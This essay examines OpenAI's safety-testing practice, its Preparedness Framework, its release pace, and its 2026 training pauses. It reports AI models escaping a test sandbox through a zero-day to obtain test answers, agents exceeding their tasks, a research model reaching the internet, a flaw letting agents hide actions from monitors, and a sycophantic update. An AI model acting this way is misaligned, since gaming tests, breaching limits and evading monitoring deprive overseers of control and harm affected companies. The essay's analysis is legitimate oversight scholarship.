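In 2023 Altman apparently told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4, didn't need the committee's approval. He cited Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel. Murati asked Kwon, who replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal".

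The representative may well be right about the model's dangers, since GPT-4 had been on sale for months. Even thezvi, who thinks the board was right to dismiss Altman, writes that skipping the review was "not crazy" and objects only to the false account of the lawyer's opinion. But a company sets up such a committee so that the executive who wants to launch doesn't also decide whether the launch needs a review. The episode is better evidence about Altman's candor than about the speed of OpenAI's releases.

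### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its checks for dangerous capabilities. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the checks into one week to meet a launch date in May. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

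A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, responded for the company. He confirmed that the tests took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week was enough. He had anticipated the problem in April and agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team did practice runs and had human testers standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some audio and video features for more safety work. She promised more time in future.

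The fallback plan makes the party look less damning, because OpenAI could have celebrated on the planned date with the older version. But the plan would not protect against a danger that a week of testing would miss. The Safety Advisory Group also had little time to consider the results, a constraint the team had warned it about.

The testers were short of time because the finished model reached them late and the launch date didn't move. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" the team member told the Post. OpenAI launched GPT-4o 189 days after GPT-4 Turbo, and a week is about 4% of that, so the shortage didn't come from releasing models too often.

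### From months to days

Eleven months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers just days to evaluate new models. One tester called this reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) shows that the report was out by 11 April. OpenAI launched o3, its strongest reasoning model at that point, on 16 April.

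When a reporter asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the revised Preparedness Framework of 15 April. The framework contains a serious argument for shorter tests: better reasoning methods let OpenAI improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it was building automated tests that could keep up. Slower "deep dives" with human experts would check that the automated tests measured the right things.

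Automated tests can run 10,000 questions through a model overnight, which would take a team of people weeks, so fewer days of testing doesn't necessarily mean less testing. But automation helps most with dangers that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding ways to get more out of it. That bound is less informative when people have less time to explore the model.

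### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas and agreeing with whatever they told it, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the failure on 2 May. While training the update, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It called this the wrong decision and promised that behavior problems could block future launches, even if the numbers looked good.

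More days of the same tests wouldn't have caught the problem. The testers who noticed it had no measurements to set against the good test results, and OpenAI trusted those results. The case supports OpenAI's account in one way, since the company released a model, saw what went wrong and fixed it quickly, but it also shows that this method leaves the public to find the faults.

### What the Preparedness Framework requires

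OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023 and a second in April 2025. The framework covers only "severe harm", which in the second version means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table compares the two versions, using the text of OpenAI (2023) for the first.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
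| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| What OpenAI rates | Risk before and after safeguards | Capability, with a separate report on safeguards |
| To release a model | Risk after safeguards must be medium or lower | A High model needs sufficient safeguards first |
| To keep developing it | Risk after safeguards must be high or lower | A Critical model needs safeguards during development too |
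| Dangers tracked | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; autonomy | Biological and chemical threats; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |

In the second version, a model counts as High for biology if it could give someone with only basic training real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It counts as Critical if it could help an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents. For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is AI speeding up OpenAI's research fivefold for several months, so that an advance that took 20 weeks in 2024 takes four.

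The loss of a testing schedule matters more than the change from rating risk to rating capability, since the first version also let OpenAI release a very capable model if its safeguards brought the remaining risk down to medium. In 2023 OpenAI promised to repeat its tests during training whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. A model trained with 100 times the effective compute of its predecessor would have passed six such doublings. In 2025 OpenAI promised to test before release, and to choose a checkpoint to test during development if its forecasts justified one, which leaves it much more discretion.

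Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development for a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is the strictest rule in the framework, but OpenAI also sets the standard for ending the halt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical models. OpenAI acknowledged in the framework that it expected to update the rules before reaching that level.

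The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject. A board committee oversees those decisions. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on what the policy requires rather than what it allows. The paper is right that nothing outside the company compels it to follow the rules. But a rule that leaders can overrule still has some force if employees can see when they overrule it. OpenAI promises to record the group's reasoning and lets employees ask for a summary of the test results. One former employee, however, told a reporter that in practice the safety procedures were so siloed that the employee could never tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept its promises.

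OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in 2025. Under the first version of the framework, a model would have been rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Fortune (2025) reported critics' concern that tests for a model's ability to spread disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI said in the new framework that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and often needs society-wide solutions. It said it would address the problem by other means, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning.

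That reply is reasonable for election leaflets, but less so for the accidental persuasion that Altman worried about six months later. That harm would build up slowly, and the framework tracks only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI partly returned to the subject in May 2026, when it included "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document on its legal obligations.

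### If a rival is less careful

The most disputed change in 2025 allows OpenAI to lower its requirements for a type of danger if another developer releases a High or Critical system of that type without comparable safeguards. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

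If anyone can already use an unprotected model for help with a cyberattack, a strict filter on ChatGPT stops few attackers and hinders many honest users. OpenAI calls this reasoning marginal risk.

The conditions still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 80%. OpenAI could cut its own figure to 81%, letting through 19 dangerous requests in every hundred instead of one, and still be more protective than its rival. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition. If every company adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

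Under a less noticed passage of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival can therefore influence an ordinary release decision even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause or announce anything.

The clause is good evidence that competition shapes OpenAI's safety rules, because OpenAI put it in writing. It is also nearly the reverse of the Charter's merge-and-assist clause.

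### GPT-5.6 Sol and the Critical threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the models used a zero-day, a previously unknown software flaw, while trying to get the answers to the test they were taking. Some safety experts said the models might have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's rules called for a halt.

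Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, which one zero-day doesn't establish. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The break-out looks a lot like the second, provided that OpenAI's test environment and Hugging Face count as well defended.

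Since two models took part, the attack doesn't show what Sol could have done alone. OpenAI evidently didn't consider Sol Critical, because in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, it described a later model, Astra, as the first to reach that level. By then it had also decided that the framework was no longer enough. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the rules to cover training as well as release. It has since required a safety review at each stage, and it accepts in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that this slows its releases.

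The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Was OpenAI unusually fast?

The next table counts main models released under a new name or version number from the launch of GPT-4 to the launch of GPT-5. It leaves out small variants and later editions of the same model.

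| Company | Models counted | Days from first to last | Average gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 | 877 | 125 days |
| Anthropic | Claude, 2, 2.1, 3, 3.5, 3.7, 4, 4.1 | 875 | 125 days |
| Google | PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 685 | 171 days |

With lesser updates included, OpenAI and Anthropic released models at about the same pace. Without those updates (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1, Claude 2.1 and Claude Opus 4.1), the average gap between releases was 175 days for OpenAI and 160 for Anthropic, so OpenAI was not clearly faster on either count.

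OpenAI and Anthropic then sped up. OpenAI's version numbers went from 5 to 5.6 in about eleven months, roughly one step every two months. Anthropic released models at the same rate, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 coming out in the six months after Opus 4.1. Google took 238 days to get from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro.

A company can release often and still test well, so the time between releases doesn't measure how careful it is. In 2025, thezvi judged that OpenAI had handled its releases more responsibly than many companies, including DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and at times Google, but less responsibly than Anthropic.

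### Did launches follow rivals' dates?

Several of OpenAI's launches came within days of a competitor's. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day. GPT-4.5 followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by three days, and GPT-5 followed Claude Opus 4.1 by two.

Coincidence could explain some of this. About a tenth of the days in the period fall within three days of the release of one of the 13 Anthropic and Google models in the table. If OpenAI had picked its dates at random, fewer than one of its eight launches would be expected to fall that close, but three did. However, eight launches are a small sample, and companies avoid the same weekends and holidays. The dates also don't show who was following whom, because a company can hurry out a finished model when it hears that a rival is about to launch.

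GPT-4o is the most suggestive case, although it isn't among the three. OpenAI presented it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, whose date had been public for months. If OpenAI wanted to present it before Google's conference, that would explain why the launch date stayed fixed while the tests shrank to a week. This is a guess, since no one quoted in the Post's article gives that reason.

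### Looking for the merge in the release record

One sign that the merge view influenced OpenAI's releases would be a product that brought people closer to AI but made little commercial sense. An example would be an unprofitable companion chatbot that OpenAI rushed out while it held a lucrative coding tool to the full testing schedule. Another sign would be an executive arguing against a delay because it would postpone the merge.

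In the disputes over safety testing, the people involved talk about launch dates, products and rivals, not a merge. After the release of GPT-4, Leike wrote to the directors that OpenAI was putting "the product and revenue above all else", with AI capabilities second and safety third. Anthropic kept the same pace under leaders who hadn't written an essay like Altman's, so the pace is almost no evidence either way about whether the merge idea influenced OpenAI.

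Brockman's remark about idle days comes closest to a non-financial reason for speed. But in it he expresses a belief that GPT-4 was useful, and almost any enthusiastic inventor might believe the same of an invention. The remark also comes from Brockman rather than Altman.

The flattering update seems to fit the merge idea more closely, because close friendship with a chatbot was one of Altman's examples of a merge and the update made OpenAI's chatbot more agreeable. However, rewarding whatever users like is also the obvious way to keep customers, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

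When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, although some users had become deeply attached to it. This is harder to reconcile with the merge view, because a company that wanted people to bond with AI would probably not have ended those relationships so abruptly to simplify its product. After an outcry, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

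## The pauses and the withheld model of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models and called off the release of another. Because stopping costs money, these decisions are a better test of OpenAI's claim to be cautious than its release dates are. The trigger came in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

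### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided project by project what could resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing development of one of its models because of cyber risks.

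On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. OpenAI considers its frontier runs among the riskiest work it does, because they can give a very capable model access to tools, sensitive systems and the internet. Forkast reported a halt of "at least two weeks", as if it were ongoing, but OpenAI described it in the past tense, so outsiders apparently learned of the pause only after it had ended.

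Some work stayed on hold, including OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run and many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical and, in the same post, declared the model's safeguards good enough for release. Because the rating and the approval came together, the rule that halts development of a Critical model never stopped anything by itself. However, OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks because it suspected the model might be Critical. The large run it had restarted four days before the post was for future versions of Astra.

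OpenAI began releasing the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another OpenAI test deliberately gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attacked them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

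OpenAI ran these tests itself, on one model. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models, a wider pause than the one in August. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, a Russian report, adds that OpenAI's agents had recently gone beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites.

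During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, but did not announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days later.

On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. There is no sign that OpenAI has released it since.

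| When | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Resumed project by project |
| Two weeks, disclosed 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Smaller runs resumed under stricter controls |
| Until 28 August | The largest reinforcement-learning run | Restarted |
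| From 7 August | Parts of Astra's development | Released from 3 September with restricted cyber functions |
| 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Restarted 1 October |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No known release |

But OpenAI has released other models. TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) calls GPT-6 Cyber OpenAI's latest release and quotes Altman calling the company's cyber models "the strongest" in the world. Amazon's cloud business offers the model to companies that want to find and fix flaws in their software. So the ability that made Astra dangerous in August had become a product by the end of the year. OpenAI can reply that defenders need such tools before attackers have them, but commercial interest would have led it to the same decision.

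### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Neither statement includes a sum of money.

According to Business Today, Brockman said that OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and moved the engineers to securing its systems. He didn't say how long the sprint lasted, so outsiders can't work out how much labor it took.

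The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 40% of the usual two months between OpenAI's version numbers. They probably delayed progress by less than 25 days, since some training continued in August and engineers can prepare the next run while the current one is on hold.

The new monitoring is a smaller burden at any one moment but has no end date. It adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. This is a different quantity from the 20% of its computing power that OpenAI once promised for aligning superintelligence. Still, OpenAI refused chips to the Superalignment team, then found them for safety when its models were breaking into other companies.

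OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks may also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security and work to defend computer systems.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much of its computing power. A company that is turning customers away can earn money elsewhere with chips it takes off training, so a chip shortage might have made the September pause less expensive and easier for OpenAI. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped on the day a model reached the internet.

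### What rivals did

OpenAI's rivals had similar accidents. According to KTVU, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its model Claude had hacked three organizations, it was announced on 5 August that Meta's Muse had hacked another company, and Google admitted in September that Gemini had got into three companies in May. Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

Anthropic also paused some work that summer. On 31 August, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that it had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that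 the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei isn't satisfied with the progress on safety by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is a lot when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to alignment and safety.

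Amodei said that no incident had led to the delay. If that is true, the delay was more purely precautionary than either of OpenAI's training pauses, which both followed a failure. It also didn't interrupt a run that had already started.

The evaluation nonprofit METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of this speedup to help from AI. At double the speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. But a company that lost six weeks would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress that year as in a full year at the old speed.

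Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei was worried that AI might soon build more powerful versions of itself without human involvement. The wait gives people some time to find a fault in the model before it helps design its successor. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei acknowledged he had previously called for 60 days.

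Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree about many things, but all three held something back within five months. Accidents and the reaction to them explain this better than anything specific to Altman does. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February but later paused anyway.

### Caution or pressure?

The pauses count against the idea that Altman neglects human control because he expects a merge, since a leader who did that would not have paused. They are as consistent with a leader who has never thought about merging as with one who thinks a merge requires alignment.

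The pauses are weaker evidence that OpenAI cared about human control if it was under outside pressure to pause. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company that cared would have a 90% chance of pausing, and an indifferent company under no outside pressure would have a 5% chance. An observer who started at even odds and saw the company pause should then be about 95% sure that it cares. If outside pressure raised the indifferent company's chance of pausing to 60%, the observer should be only 60% sure. OpenAI's situation was much closer to the second case.

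Liability was one source of pressure. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any of them might have a claim against it. If OpenAI had kept training the same kind of model in the same environment, it would have found it hard to persuade a court that it had been careful. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, too late to have caused the pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen in July that a similar suit might come.

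In August the Office of Rep. Lieu, a member of Congress, published an article that set OpenAI's statement about Astra beside a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. In that light, OpenAI's decision to inform the White House before anyone required it to looks sensible. A voluntary pause can also weaken the case for a compulsory one. On 9 September, however, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI was asking for outside rules.

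OpenAI also had a stock-market listing in mind, having filed confidential papers in June. Investors dislike delays, but they would dislike another Hugging Face incident even more. Anthropic's experience suggests that caution may not hurt a share price. The company had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay. They may have risen for other reasons, and OpenAI couldn't have known in August how investors would react. Still, the rise makes it harder to assume that every pause is a commercial sacrifice.

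In September, Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). This reason concerns reputation, so it would apply even if the danger were small, as long as the public believed it was large.

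OpenAI also faced pressure from employees. Siddiqui mentions resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers as background to a September all-hands meeting where Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. Constantin counts a July appeal by 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies among the forerunners of the November proposal for limits on superintelligence. Researchers are difficult to replace, and OpenAI had already lost some around the end of the Superalignment team because they concluded that the company didn't listen.

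These pressures can explain why OpenAI paused at some point, but they explain the timing less well. OpenAI paused after models had escaped and resumed once it had made repairs. It didn't pause when it filed for a listing or when employees resigned. This suggests that executives took the security problem seriously, at least as a practical matter. We can't tell from the timing whether they were thinking about humanity's future or about the risk of their models breaking into another company.

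GPT-6.1 Astra is the more interesting case because OpenAI could probably have released it with warnings and restrictions, as it had done with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave up the release after its researchers objected. But it also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because an agent that does things its user hasn't authorized is a bad product. A bank that asked such an agent to tidy up its records would worry about what else the agent might do. No one has published the internal discussion that would show whether the safety reason or the commercial one weighed more.

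Nobody quoted in these accounts mentions a merge. The closest sign of the idea's influence is that OpenAI kept its consumer products running during both pauses and introduced its always-on agents, Dots, on 29 September, two days before training resumed. These decisions are consistent with wanting people to grow closer to AI, but also with needing the revenue.

### Which came first, the words or the incidents?

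Altman had talked about human control for years before July, so his later statements about it are harder to regard as damage control. In 2023 he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's statement on superintelligence that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems.

On 26 April 2026, about three months before the incident, Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other laboratories to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". On 8 June, also before the incident, he and Pachocki wrote for OpenAI that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control".

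After July, Altman applied these ideas more directly to OpenAI. On 28 July, a week after the company disclosed the break-in, he told a podcast audience that OpenAI might need to pace its development, Forkast reports. In September he said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it could make a credible case that people could control and monitor it. In April he had expected such pauses to involve cooperation with others, but OpenAI had already paused alone before the interview and did so again five days after it. The November essay on human control came after all the pauses.

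Altman's earlier statements make it less likely that he invented the concern to get through a crisis. They also make OpenAI's safeguards before the crisis look worse. OpenAI admitted in August that it hadn't monitored all the training runs and other uses in which its models had tools, because it had concentrated on those it considered most dangerous. So when Altman promised human control in June, OpenAI wasn't monitoring some of the research that needed it. In an interview with Fortune, he called the incident OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, but also said he had had "almost a decade" to prepare for this moment.

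Given this order of events, Altman may have held the belief sincerely but not let it override the schedule until something went wrong. It is also possible that he made the statements in June and OpenAI paused in August because each was useful at the time. The evidence of sincerity would be stronger if OpenAI had delayed a model for the sake of human control in the spring, when no one was demanding it.

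### The doubters and OpenAI's answer

Landymore responded to Altman's warning that AI was moving too fast with "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The joke is partly fair, because Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace and had just shown that he could stop its training. But he can't stop anyone else's, which is why he and Brockman want shared standards. Their argument is sound, but OpenAI could also use it as an excuse to do little until the standards exist, which may take a long time.

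Siddiqui's headline calls OpenAI's assurances a "pinkie promise", and some of the company's own employees have similar doubts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a growing gap between what AI can do and what people can control. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some employees feared executives would put profits first. Some wanted training to stop altogether, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

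An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Altman told Fortune that he believed in the technology's potential to improve lives, "but we will not put the world in harm's way to get there". Within days of the November essay, he predicted on stage at an Amazon conference that the next generation of models would be "like the smartest thing in the universe". This did not strictly contradict the essay, which also called for smarter AI, but the audience of business customers heard much more about the benefits than about the limits.

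Independent checks would reassure doubters more than further promises would. METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing an outside review. But until someone confirms the repairs, the public has only the company's word that the system it restarted on 1 October is safer than it was before the pause.

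Keeping a model from the public doesn't remove the danger, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios. The models that got out in July and September were in testing or research at OpenAI. GPT-6.1 Astra may pose no danger to customers who can't use it, but OpenAI's staff still have to contain it.
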